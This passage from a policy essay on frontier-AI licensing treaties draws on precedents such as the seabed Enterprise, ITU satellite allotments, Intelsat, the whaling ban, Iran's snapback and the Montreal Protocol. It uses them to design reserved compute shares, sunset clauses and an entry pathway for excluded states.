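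For two other kinds of deposit, where equal sites are harder to identify, the council let applicants offer a future stake in a joint venture with the Enterprise instead of giving up half their claim at once. Every applicant for one kind and three of the four contractors for the other chose the stake.

### The terms that industrial states refused

A reserved area is useless without mining equipment, so Annex III of the 1982 Convention required contractors to make their technology available to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy an equivalent on the open market. Developing countries working in a reserved area could benefit from the same duty. Member states also had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, half of it through interest-free loans.

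The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the Convention. The United States already had its own seabed mining law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure* notes that Congress passed it in 1980 as an interim measure to encourage a comprehensive treaty. By late 1993 the Convention had enough ratifications to enter into force, but nearly all of them came from developing countries, which lacked the money and equipment to mine the seabed.

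Governments therefore negotiated a second agreement in 1994, which cancelled the compulsory transfer of technology, the duty to finance the first mine, and most of the treaty's provisions for a review conference. The Enterprise and developing countries would have to buy the technology they needed or obtain it through joint ventures. If that failed, the Authority could only ask contractors and their governments to help, while respecting intellectual property. The reserved areas survived, but if the Enterprise has not applied to work an area within fifteen years, the contractor that gave it up may apply to have it back, provided it offers to take the Enterprise as a partner. The fifteen years run from the date the Enterprise becomes independent or the date the area was reserved, whichever is later.

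The 1994 changes brought in most of the industrial states. The International Seabed Authority (2026) now has 172 members, including the European Union, and 155 of them have joined the 1994 agreement, which takes precedence over the Convention's original text. The United States signed that agreement, but the Senate has never approved the Convention. Latecomers gave up help with technology and money, and the state that had objected most strongly still did not join. The drafters of an AI treaty would face a harder choice, because a duty to hand over model weights and training methods would alarm security officials as well as companies.

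### What the reserved areas have yielded

By 2024, companies sponsored by seven developing countries had contracts to explore 502,411 km² of the seabed reserved in the site bank, over a third of the area applicants had contributed for nodules. The seven were Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati, Singapore, the Cook Islands, China and Jamaica. Together, China and Singapore held about a quarter of the total. China counts as a developing country under the seabed regime, and its companies have both contributed reserved areas and drawn on them. An AI regime that reserved capacity for latecomers would need a rule for when a state no longer counts as a latecomer.

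Nauru and Tonga were the first to obtain contracts, in 2011, but the companies they sponsor belong entirely to a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. The two governments supply the legal right to the area, and the firm supplies the money and technology. The governments earn income from this arrangement without becoming seabed miners.

Nobody has earned anything from mining yet. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Authority has been writing the rules for commercial mining since 2014. Its council ended its July 2026 session without finishing them and will resume in March 2027. It is still undecided how to share the income, and the fund that might distribute it exists only as a concept note. By contrast, the Convention sets rates for oil and minerals from the outer continental shelf, where a coastal state must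 pay 1% of the value or volume of production from the sixth year, rising to 7% by the twelfth. A formula like that makes a claim on income easier to believe, since the holder can at least calculate what it is owed.

The Enterprise has fared worst. The International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026) lists the Enterprise's staff as an interim director general and one research assistant. The Enterprise is looking for a partner to provide capital and technology for mining the reserved areas, which it would contribute. Talks with one candidate are encouraging, but some others have hesitated because there are no mining rules.

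Contractors from rich countries have not mined commercially either, and 45 countries want a moratorium or a pause because of the possible damage to marine life, so it would be unfair to blame all this on reserving areas. But a right to an area alone did not attract capital to the Enterprise, and the developing countries that got furthest did so by finding a foreign company.

### Washington's separate route

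In March 2025, The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would seek permission to mine under the 1980 US law, without waiting for the Authority. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Long Road to Exploit Deep Sea Minerals* (2025) recounts what followed. The Authority's secretary-general said any such permit would violate international law, and nearly 40 countries, along with Russia and China, agreed. On 24 April, President Trump signed an order to promote American seabed mining, including in international waters. The company applied five days later.

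The areas it wants include some that the treaty had reserved for latecomers. The Authority puts the overlap between applications made outside the treaty and areas reserved for the Enterprise at about 80,000 km², roughly the size of one full contract area. According to Greenpeace International's *Inquiry on Potential Breaches by ISA Contractors* (2026), Nauru and Tonga have revised their agreements with the company so that they receive additional payments if one of its subsidiaries mines under American authorisation. Greenpeace campaigns against seabed mining, but the published agreements support its account on this point, and Völkerrechtsblog also describes such a clause in Nauru's agreement. The Authority's other members would get none of these payments. Another American applicant, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., has no sponsoring state, as the NUS Centre for International Law points out, so no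 developing country would have a part in its project.

The Authority has responded cautiously. In July 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc., the company's Nauru subsidiary, complained in its *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2026) that the Authority had singled it out without holding a hearing or disclosing its evidence. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls this case and a parallel one from Tonga's contractor the first contentious proceedings brought before the Law of the Sea tribunal's seabed chamber. On 18 July 2026 the chamber allowed the inquiry to continue, provided that it respected due process. The same month the council found that the Nauru contractor met the criteria for renewal and extended its contract for five years. The company therefore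 keeps its rights under the treaty while it asks the US government for rights outside it.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the US permits, announced in August that the application contained all the required information. On 9 November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Conservation groups had already sued over an earlier step. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says NOAA certified one of the company's exploration applications without letting the public see the relevant documents.

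The United States never ratified the Convention, so it is not quite breaking a promise to latecomers, though Völkerrechtsblog argues that, as a signatory of the 1994 agreement, it is still bound not to defeat that agreement's purpose. This distinction offers little reassurance to a government with a reserved share. The seabed share was safe while no powerful state wanted it badly enough, and the treaty gave the other members no easy way to stop a state that did. Reserved chips in a data centre in Virginia would be more exposed than reserved seabed.

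### An orbital position for every state

Satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, stay over the same point on the ground, which makes them useful for broadcasting and telephone links. Satellites that use the same frequencies interfere with each other if they are too close together. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, traditionally gave priority to whoever filed first. Developing countries objected for the same reason they had over the seabed.

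In 1988 the ITU's members adopted a plan, now Appendix 30B of the Radio Regulations, that gives every member state an allotment. It consists of a position in geostationary orbit, 800 megahertz of bandwidth in each direction and a beam that covers the national territory. The state doesn't have to apply for the allotment or show that it can build a satellite, and the allotment doesn't expire if it goes unused.

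Most of the allotments have never had a satellite. A satellite and its launch can cost a few hundred million dollars, and a beam that covers one small country brings in few customers, so most governments find it cheaper to rent capacity from an established operator. The plan lets operators run additional systems in the reserved frequencies as long as they protect the national allotments. The leading states therefore give up little, which is probably one reason the reservation has lasted.

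A reserved share can lose value if its holder does not defend it. Under a separate ITU plan for broadcasting satellites, a state that did not reply to another state's proposal within four months was treated as agreeing to it. Some developing countries' allotments deteriorated as new systems accumulated around them, and in 2019 ITU members gave the worst-affected countries priority in applying for replacements. An AI regime that let leading states borrow reserved capacity would need to treat silence as refusal.

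### How the American share of Intelsat shrank

Intelsat was the international organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. In 1964 the United States was far ahead of its partners in satellite technology, so the first agreement gave it 61% of the shares, held by Comsat, a private company that Congress had created. New members could join and dilute everybody's holding, but their combined quota could not exceed 17%, so Comsat's share could never fall below 50.6%. A permanent agreement, signed in 1971 and in force from 1973, removed this guaranteed majority.

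| | 1964 interim agreement | 1971 permanent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| US ownership | 61% at first, never below 50.6% | Follows the US share of the network's use |
| US votes on the governing board | Equal to its ownership | Follow use, with a ceiling of 40% |
| Votes needed for an important decision | Comsat's own votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all but three of the governors |
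| Manager of the network | Comsat | The organisation's own staff, after a transition |

Under the first agreement, Comsat could block any important decision but needed some support to pass one. Under the second, the other members could outvote it if nearly all of them agreed. As their traffic grew, the formula increased their shares, and the American share had fallen to about a quarter by the early 1980s. Because the formula set the shares, no committee had to decide each year whether Brazil or Nigeria deserved a larger one. Members paid for their shares and earned a return on them, and even the smallest user could hold 0.05%.

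The United States had good reasons to accept dilution of its share. A satellite over the Atlantic could earn nothing without European ground stations and telephone connections, and foreign telephone authorities controlled both. The United States also wanted a single global network, which a rival European system would have prevented. It still needed partners after signing the agreement, and this continuing need is the condition that makes a promise believable in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

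Frontier AI only partly meets that condition. American developers want foreign customers, but they can train a model without them. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have more leverage because they supply machines or parts for advanced chips, so they could ask for terms like those of 1971. Kenya or Peru could not do so alone, but would benefit if the suppliers insisted on a formula that applied to everyone.

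Holding shares in Intelsat also did not give members the ability to build or launch satellites. When France and West Germany wanted an American rocket to launch Symphonie, their own communications satellite, the United States agreed only on condition that they use the satellite for experiments and not commercially. That condition helped persuade European governments to develop their own launcher, Ariane. A part-owner of a frontier AI project might similarly have good access to models but no route to a programme of its own.

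### A tenth of the world's frontier computing power

A licensing regime that capped the world's computing capacity for frontier training could reserve part of that capacity for latecomers. Suppose the cap is the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips. For comparison, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives October 2025 figures of 1,079,000 H100 equivalents for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7.

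The regime reserves 10% of the cap for forty excluded states, split equally. The United States and China divide the rest in proportion to what they have now. The last column assumes that chips run without interruption at the speed Scher and colleagues use.

| Holder | H100 equivalents | FLOP in twelve weeks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 741,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ |
| China | 159,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| All forty latecomers together | 100,000 | 7.5 × 10²⁶ |
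| One latecomer | 2,500 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

In twelve weeks, one latecomer could do about as much computing as Belfield estimates OpenAI used for its 2023 model, GPT-4. If the forty states pooled their chips, they could do nearly twelve times as much in the same period as Epoch AI estimates was used for GPT-5, a 2025 model. An equal division would seem fair to everyone but leave each state well behind, so the regime should allow holders to combine their shares or lend them to one another.

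Even a single share would be enough to complete a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP within five days, so reserving shares for states could not replace licensing them. Until a state qualified for a licence, it could use its chips to run finished models or train smaller ones.

States that were not ready could lease their chips back to the leading states. At an assumed net rent of $1 per chip per hour, the whole reserve would earn $876 million a year, or about $22 million for each of the forty states. The chips would stay in use, like the spare frequencies under the satellite plan, and each holder could recall its share on, say, a year's notice. A leading state might refuse to return them, but because a known number of chips would be due on a known date, its refusal would be much harder to disguise than a slow answer to an application.

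The reserve should be a percentage of the cap, not a fixed number of chips. If the cap doubled every year, a reserve of 100,000 chips that started at 10% of the total would shrink to 0.3% in five years. The regime would also have to measure performance instead of counting chips, or the leading states could fill the reserve with their oldest hardware. A version of the seabed rule might help. A developer would divide each new batch of chips into lots, and the latecomers' representative would choose among them.

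### A project that bridge powers own together

Abecassis and colleagues propose a jointly owned project for "AI bridge powers", countries that have their own researchers, data and computing centres but lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone. Members would pool these resources to train frontier models. The project would have a few core sites, with other computing centres spread among the members, and its managers could act quickly without waiting for every government to agree.

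Pooling makes sense because a training run costs the same however many countries share the result, while a country's spending on running the model rises with its number of users. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost over $20 billion. They warn that the underlying figures are unreliable. The European Union has planned five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027, so each would roughly equal the whole reserve in the example above.

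The proposal also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers who come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the pool, because it includes people who emigrated to California years ago and may not want to return. The proposal relies on good salaries and a responsible purpose to attract researchers. It adds that Meta seems to have struggled to reach the frontier, despite plenty of chips and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers.

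An excluded state could buy shares in a project like this instead of going through a difficult licence application. The regime would license and inspect one project instead of forty national ones, which should also worry the leading states less. Members with different interests would find it harder to agree to cut anyone off, as Abecassis and colleagues note, whereas a single government faces few such obstacles.

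However, the founders would then become gatekeepers themselves. The proposal suggests different levels of participation, from founding members to research partners, and mentions access proportional to contributions as one possibility. It leaves the details to the founders and reserves no shares for states that join later. On those terms, France and South Korea would do well, and Laos might get a research partnership. Intelsat's rules suggest a remedy: a small minimum share for any state that wants one, a formula that adjusts ownership as use changes, and a cap on the largest member's votes.

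The project also depends on the United States, the country it is meant to be independent of. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that the project would in practice need American chips for its computing power, and that their plan assumes continued access to them. A licensing regime could solve this by guaranteeing the project a supply of chips. Without a guarantee, the US government could limit the partnership whenever it became a serious competitor, much as it did with Symphonie.

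### Chips, power and skilled people

The obvious objection to reserved shares is that they are worthless to countries that cannot use them. A leading state can safely promise 2,500 chips' worth of capacity to a country that has no data centre, and then present itself as fair. The seabed and satellite cases provide considerable support for this objection.

For a single share, a latecomer could get the electricity and money more easily than the chips and staff. With cooling and other equipment, 2,500 H100s need around 3.5 megawatts, which most countries could supply. At the price Scher and colleagues give, the chips would cost about $78 million. That is a lot for Laos but not for Indonesia, and a fund could lend the money against the rent. Chips are harder to secure because the supplier's government can refuse the export licence. A reservation would have to either oblige the supplier states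 to deliver the chips by a fixed date or place them from the start in a country that neither the holder nor the leading state controls.

Skilled staff are harder to provide, since nobody can hold engineers in reserve. The Convention requires seabed contractors to train people from developing countries, and an AI regime could likewise reserve training places for them on licensed projects. Some trainees would stay abroad afterwards for the pay. These places would still be among the more useful things to reserve, because what people learn about training frontier models is mostly unpublished and a government cannot take it back from them.

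The frontier will have moved by the time a latecomer is ready. A share set as a percentage of the cap keeps up with growth in hardware, but it does not provide the methods that leading developers discover and keep secret. The 1982 Convention required compulsory technology transfer to address this problem, but industrial states rejected that requirement. A latecomer with its own chips but ten-year-old methods could not compete, even with a reserved share. In a co-owned project, it would share in whatever the project learned, so advances at the frontier would disadvantage it less, as long as the project itself kept up.

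An unused share can still be valuable. Nauru has never built a mining vessel, but it has an agreement that pays it if production starts, and its contractor has standing to take the regulator to court. A government that mainly wants income, or some say in how the regime treats it, may be satisfied with that. A government that wants its own frontier programme should ask first for places for its engineers and then for chips, with a delivery date for both.

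## Sunset and review clauses

A latecomer with chips in reserve still cannot train a frontier model until its exclusion ends. Four kinds of clause affect when that happens. A sunset clause ends a restriction on a set date or event unless the parties act to renew it. A review clause requires the parties to reconsider the restriction but leaves it in force until they change it. An automatic adjustment changes the restriction according to a timetable or formula, with no further decision. A right of withdrawal lets one party leave while the restriction continues to bind the rest.

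Negotiators can combine sunset and review clauses. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that after about fourteen years any signatory of the Washington Naval Treaty could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, as Japan did. An ordinary right to withdraw alone is less useful to an excluded state. If Kenya left a licensing regime, it would still have no licence and would probably lose its supply of chips, whereas a leading state could leave and keep its laboratories.

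### When the members cannot agree

The default rule determines what happens to a restriction if the members reach no decision, and therefore which side has to find the votes. Suppose a regime has fifty members and any decision needs a three-quarters majority, or 38 votes. Thirteen members can block a decision. If exclusion continues by default, a leading state and twelve allies can keep it in place indefinitely. If exclusion ends by default, thirteen excluded states can end it by refusing to renew it. Where the members decide by consensus, one objector is enough in either case.

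| If there is no decision | Who gains by blocking | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion continues | Leading states | It becomes permanent |
| The whole treaty ends | Excluded states, and any leading state tired of its own limits | Inspections and safety rules end too |
| Exclusion ends for every state | Excluded states | Unready states begin frontier training |
| Exclusion ends for states that meet the criteria | Qualified applicants | Members fight over who has qualified |

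Letting exclusion continue by default is defensible on safety grounds, because if members disagree about whether wider access is safe, they can reverse a delay more easily than an admission. But a leading state would then never have to show that the danger was real, since it could always say truthfully that the evidence was incomplete.

If exclusion ends by default, the leading states have to ask for a renewal and will probably have to offer something in return. But excluded states have less leverage if the whole treaty lapses along with their exclusion, because they would also lose the limits on their neighbours, as non-nuclear states would have if the Non-Proliferation Treaty had lapsed in 1995. They might also still be unable to buy chips, since the United States could keep restricting exports under its own law.

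### A whaling review due by 1990

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments set catch limits, voted to reduce commercial catches to zero from the 1986 season. Its members were uncertain how many whales were left. The decision required them to keep the ban "under review, based upon the best scientific advice" and, by 1990 "at the latest", to make a comprehensive assessment of the ban's effects and "consider modification" (reproduced in California Coastal Commission, 2010).

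The ban on commercial whaling is still in force. It appears in the International Whaling Commission's list of binding rules, the *1946 Whaling Convention Schedule* (2018), which dates from 28 years after the review was due. The review clause obliged members to assess and consider, which they could do without allowing any catches. In 1994 they accepted a scientific method for calculating sustainable catches, but they have never used it to set commercial limits.

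Changing the International Whaling Commission's schedule of whaling rules takes three-quarters of the votes. Thirty-seven members attended the 1982 meeting, so if all had voted, the ban on commercial whaling would have needed 28 votes, and ten members could have blocked it. Once the ban was in force, ten could also block its repeal. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

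The clause does not explain all of this. Many governments now oppose commercial whaling however many whales there are, and some would have fought to renew the ban if it had carried an end date. Still, a whaling country that took the 1982 reasoning at face value would have expected whaling to resume once the data improved. Leading AI states could similarly exclude others because of uncertainty about safety and later come to prefer having fewer competitors.

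The whaling rules have also contained a sunset clause. According to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* (1989), a prohibition covering the Indian Ocean would apply "until 24 October 1992 unless the Commission decides otherwise." Its supporters had to win another vote to keep it, and in 1992 they renewed it with no end date. A sunset clause therefore guarantees a restricted state a vote in which supporters of the restriction need the majority, but the restricted state may still lose.

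### Dated limits on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal and set end dates for the UN's own restrictions. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains that the restrictions on arms sales would last five years and those on missile transfers eight. According to a United Nations summary, all the resolution's provisions would end after ten years, on 18 October 2025, and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda.

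The resolution also contained a mechanism, known as snapback, for restoring the old sanctions. If a participant in the deal complained of serious non-performance, the sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within thirty days to keep them lifted. A veto normally blocks sanctions, but here any permanent member could restore them by vetoing that resolution.

The encyclopedia article *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231* records that the United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although international inspectors were still certifying Iran's compliance. The United States had participated for less than three years, while the UN resolution was to run for ten. A year after the withdrawal, Iran announced that it would begin suspending its commitments.

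The UN dates were more reliable at first. In August 2020 the Security Council rejected a US proposal to extend the arms restrictions, which then lapsed on schedule. But in 2025 Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of violating the deal and triggered snapback. Russia and China proposed a "technical extension" of the ten-year term to 18 April 2026 to allow more time for talks, according to the draft reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library. The Council did not adopt it, and the sanctions returned about three weeks before they would have ended permanently.

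Governments still disagree about which clause took effect. Iran's foreign ministry declared on 18 October 2025 that Resolution 2231 and its restrictions had ended (Iran Watch, *Press Statement on the Expiration of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231*, 2025), and Russia and China agree. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitors the restored sanctions, with eleven Council members voting in favour and two abstaining (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, treats the sanctions themselves as still in place.

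Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning in 2025, because inaction restored them. A year later, with the same voting power, they could end the monitoring because it would lapse if no action was taken.

Iran's case is discouraging for an excluded AI state because the end dates applied only to the UN restrictions. The United States could impose its own at any time, and for most purposes those mattered more to Iran's economy. An excluded AI state would face the same problem if its exclusion ended on the promised day but the country supplying its chips then refused an export licence. Iran had also broken some of its commitments by 2025, so its case is weaker evidence of how leading states would treat a country that had kept all of them.

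### Ten extra years under the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Its latecomers wanted more time to use something that richer countries were giving up, whereas states seeking an AI licence would want permission to start something that others already do. Its timetable is nevertheless the most successful of the four cases. According to Finke, no state has withdrawn from the Protocol.

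Under UNEP's *Article 5*, the UN environment agency's text of the Montreal Protocol rule, a developing country qualified for extra time to comply if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main controlled chemicals, either when it joined or at any time until 1 January 1999. A government could work out from its own production and trade figures whether it was below the limit, but not whether others would accept it as a developing country.

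Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries that qualified could delay each step of the phase-out by ten years. Industrial countries agreed in 1990 to stop consuming CFCs by 2000 and later moved the deadline up to 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. For HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many uses, developing countries had to freeze consumption in 2013 and cut it to 32.5% of the baseline by 2025. They must reach zero in 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment. Each step takes effect on its date, with no vote on whether a particular country is ready.

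The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets its parties change the timetable when the science changes. They must assess the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. They can then tighten the limits for everyone, including parties that voted against the change, which normally takes effect six months after formal notice. If the parties can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries that have extra time to comply and a majority of the other parties.

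That last requirement replaced one that favoured the biggest users. Until the parties amended the rule in 1990, the two-thirds had to represent at least half of total consumption, as the amendment published by UNEP shows, so a few industrial economies could have blocked any change. The original 1987 *Montreal Protocol* also made action the default, with a 50% cut taking effect unless a two-thirds majority decided otherwise.

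The timetable was easier to accept because a fund financed by industrial countries meets "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra expense of switching to other chemicals. The industrial countries had a lasting reason to pay, because the ozone layer would not recover unless developing countries kept cutting their use of ozone-depleting chemicals for the next two decades. In a licensing regime, the leading states would lose their reason to pay if their lead grew and they needed less help from the others.

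A regime could still use the arrangement for steps short of a licence. Excluded states below a published level of computing power could receive larger chip allowances on fixed dates, and expert panels could recommend changes that would need separate majorities of licensed and unlicensed states. The leading states would accept this more easily than a right to train frontier models from a set date, because an extra thousand chips would not quickly create a rival.

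### A conference cancelled before it met

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention gave developing countries a chance to rewrite the seabed mining rules if those rules disappointed them. Article 155 called for a review conference fifteen years after commercial mining began. The conference would review, among other things, whether miners had worked the areas reserved for latecomers as effectively as other areas and whether anyone had gained a monopoly.

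This clause required members to seek consensus, but if they had not agreed after five years, three-quarters of them could adopt amendments. The amendments would bind every party, including those that had refused them, once three-quarters had ratified them. Existing contracts would keep their terms.

The leading mining states objected to this. In January 1982, US President Reagan made American support conditional on no amendment taking effect without the approval of the participating states, including that of the US Senate. The final text did not meet this condition. In July, Reagan (1982) announced that the United States would not sign and called binding amendments "clearly incompatible" with its approach to such treaties.

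Twelve years later, industrial states won the removal of the review conference and the three-quarters vote through the *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994). Members may now review the same questions at any time if the seabed authority's 36-member Council recommends it. But the Council has to approve amendments to the mining rules by consensus, so one formal objection is enough to stop them. The agreement also offers a Council seat to the state that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force. That state is the United States, which could take the seat if it joined.

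The conference would have been years away in any case, because the fifteen-year term was to start with commercial mining, which nobody has begun. If mining had begun in 2027, delegates would have met in 2042 and could not have passed a disputed amendment until 2047. When a term starts with an event, the timing depends on whoever can bring that event about. An AI treaty should therefore start its review term on a calendar date. If it promised a review once researchers had solved the alignment problem, excluded states would be left waiting on laboratories in California and Beijing.

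A clause that lets a future majority bind leading states appeals to latecomers because it could override those states' objections, and leading states refuse it for the same reason. Reagan rejected the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982 partly because later amendments could bind the United States without its consent. A milder clause, such as one that ends a single applicant's exclusion without changing the leading states' own rights, might have a better chance of surviving the negotiations.

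### Finke's five-year term

Finke's work addresses how an AI treaty should end more directly than other existing work on such treaties. It covers limits on all the parties, mainly a ceiling on the computing power used in training, but not entry by outsiders. It assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, while some weaker states stay out.

Finke examines eight treaty cases, including START, the NPT, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None specifies conditions that would end the whole treaty once it had served its purpose. They deal mainly with states that want to leave early. Finke therefore proposes four tests for a "relaxation condition", meaning a condition for raising the ceiling. The first is accuracy, which means the condition should track the real level of risk even when companies try to game it. The second is verifiability, which means outsiders should be able to tell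 when it is met. The third is sovereignty, which means it should leave states enough control over their own policy that they are not driven to cheat. The fourth is precedent, which means similar conditions should have worked before. Finke gives accuracy the most weight and precedent the least.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
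| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

These are Finke's own qualitative grades, and no condition scores well on every criterion. A date is easy to check but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safer. Developers who expect the limit to expire can also prepare, for instance, to start training as soon as it does.

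Finke's recommendation combines several of these. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

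The proposal does not specify what happens if the parties agree on neither an extension nor an ending. Since the agreement is supposed to end after five years, it would presumably lapse, so any party could end it by refusing every other option. Finke suggests that a designated group of signatories could decide instead if unanimity seems unlikely. If that group were only the United States and China, the other members would have no say in the decision, which is the position an excluded state starts in. Finke identifies a similar problem with requiring a global project before the limits can end, since any state whose participation was required could keep them in force by staying out.

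The four-month notice period comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a frontier run and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier facility so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt facility would take twelve, so members would have time to respond and stay ahead. But an excluded member that had sent its engineers home would need years to rebuild its programme, so four months' warning of an American withdrawal would help it little. A leading state should have to give much longer notice than other members, or leave something behind when it withdraws.

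An excluded state would also want to apply a test from the entry criteria and ask whether it can meet the condition through its own work. A condition based on progress in safety research would do poorly on this test, since that progress depends mostly on work in the leading states.

### Ending exclusion one applicant at a time

A licensing treaty could avoid much of the trade-off between leverage and safety by setting different defaults for its safety duties and its exclusions. Inspections, security rules, incident reporting and any ceiling that binds everyone would continue until the members agreed to change them. The bar on a particular state would lapse a fixed time after that state showed that it met the published entry criteria.

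Suppose Brazil applies in January 2029, and auditors report in June that it meets the criteria. Its exclusion would end in December unless members voted to delay that date. They would have to give reasons and reach a majority like the ozone treaty's, with both licensed and unlicensed states in favour. Each delay could last up to six months, and only two would be allowed, so Brazil would get its licence by December 2030 at the latest, provided that it still met the criteria.

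The seabed authority already has this kind of default for mining contracts. If its expert commission recommends an application and the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the application counts as approved, so a slow or divided Council cannot block a recommended applicant by failing to act.

Leading states would have to persuade other governments that a delay was justified, and it would be hard to win a majority of the unlicensed states by arguing that the American lead needs protecting. A majority might be easier to win for other reasons, because excluded states also compete with one another. Argentina could vote to delay Brazil, or Pakistan to delay India. The number of postponements therefore needs a limit.

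This poses much less safety risk than ending exclusion for everyone on one date, since a country with no working regulator would stay out until it had one. But more would depend on the criteria and the auditors. A government that wanted to keep Brazil out would argue that Brazil's inspectors were not independent, instead of arguing about the deadline. A treaty that let the leading states decide such questions would gain very little.

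### How long a term can last

Scher and colleagues report that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, they would become 243 times as efficient over a five-year term, and a training run at a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match one that takes roughly 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Even the ozone treaty's procedure would be slow by this standard. Its parties convene expert panels at least a year before an assessment, circulate proposals six months before the meeting that decides on them, and normally wait another six months or more for a change to take effect. If this took two years, algorithms would become nine times as efficient in the meantime. An AI panel would therefore have to sit permanently, and a threshold would have to adjust by formula between its reports.

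Very short terms cause other problems. In the earlier example, the leading state had reason to keep its promise for only the first thirteen months, so an excluded state would want its exclusion to end within a year. But few governments could build a competent regulator and secure data centres that quickly. Annual renewals would also make it hard for the excluded state to plan, because a finance ministry is unlikely to fund a ten-year programme based on a rule that expires within a year.

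Changes of government also limit how far ahead a state can credibly promise access. Any five-year term includes at least one US presidential election, and a new administration dropped the 2025 US chip tiers after four months. Governments are more likely to keep promises that fall due while they are still in office, which is another reason to deliver some access early.

No single period suits every provision. The regime could adjust technical thresholds at least once a year and accept applications whenever a state was ready. Capping the exclusion of qualified states at about five years seems defensible, although the right figure depends on how quickly regulators can learn the job, which no one has tested yet.

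### If a leading state breaks its side

A leading state might refuse a qualified applicant, train above an agreed ceiling or walk out after other states have held back for years. Whether that should release those states from their own restraint is partly a legal question. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers "material breach", which means repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If a party to a multilateral treaty commits a material breach, the others can unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty. A state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any innocent party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position.

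A refused applicant would get little from the right to suspend the treaty only towards the state that breached it. Brazil, for example, cannot train a frontier model with respect to the United States while refraining from it with respect to Argentina. It would have to argue that the refusal had radically changed every party's position, which would be plausible if a leading state had secretly broken a ceiling on training, but much less so if it had turned down one application. The leading state could also reply that the treaty's essential purpose was safety and that the entry pathway was secondary. Drafters can settle both points in advance by calling the pathway essential and stating the consequences of a breach, since Article 60 allows a treaty to set its own rules on breaches.

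(Finke discusses a different route, Article 62, which in narrow cases lets a state leave after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. The likeliest trigger, in Finke's view, is an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members. A treaty that had foreseen slow progress on admissions could hardly treat slow progress as unforeseen.)

Automatic release would increase what the leading state loses by breaking its promise. In the earlier example, that state would keep its word only if reneging made it lose another 35, and the prospect of forty states resuming their programmes might well be enough. But if frontier training by unprepared states is dangerous, releasing them would also punish Kenya and Norway for something Washington did. A leading state might also doubt that the others would carry out a threat that endangered themselves. And a government that already wanted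 to leave would have a strong incentive to find a breach.

Iran has been through a version of this without an agreed procedure, and it and the Western governments could each point to a real failure by the other side. Iran waited a year after the United States left the nuclear deal, then began to suspend its own commitments. The European governments later relied on Iran's violations to restore UN sanctions. According to Iran International, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the UN in October 2025 that his country would drop its remaining commitments, and said it had kept the deal "in good faith" while the United States had broken the law.

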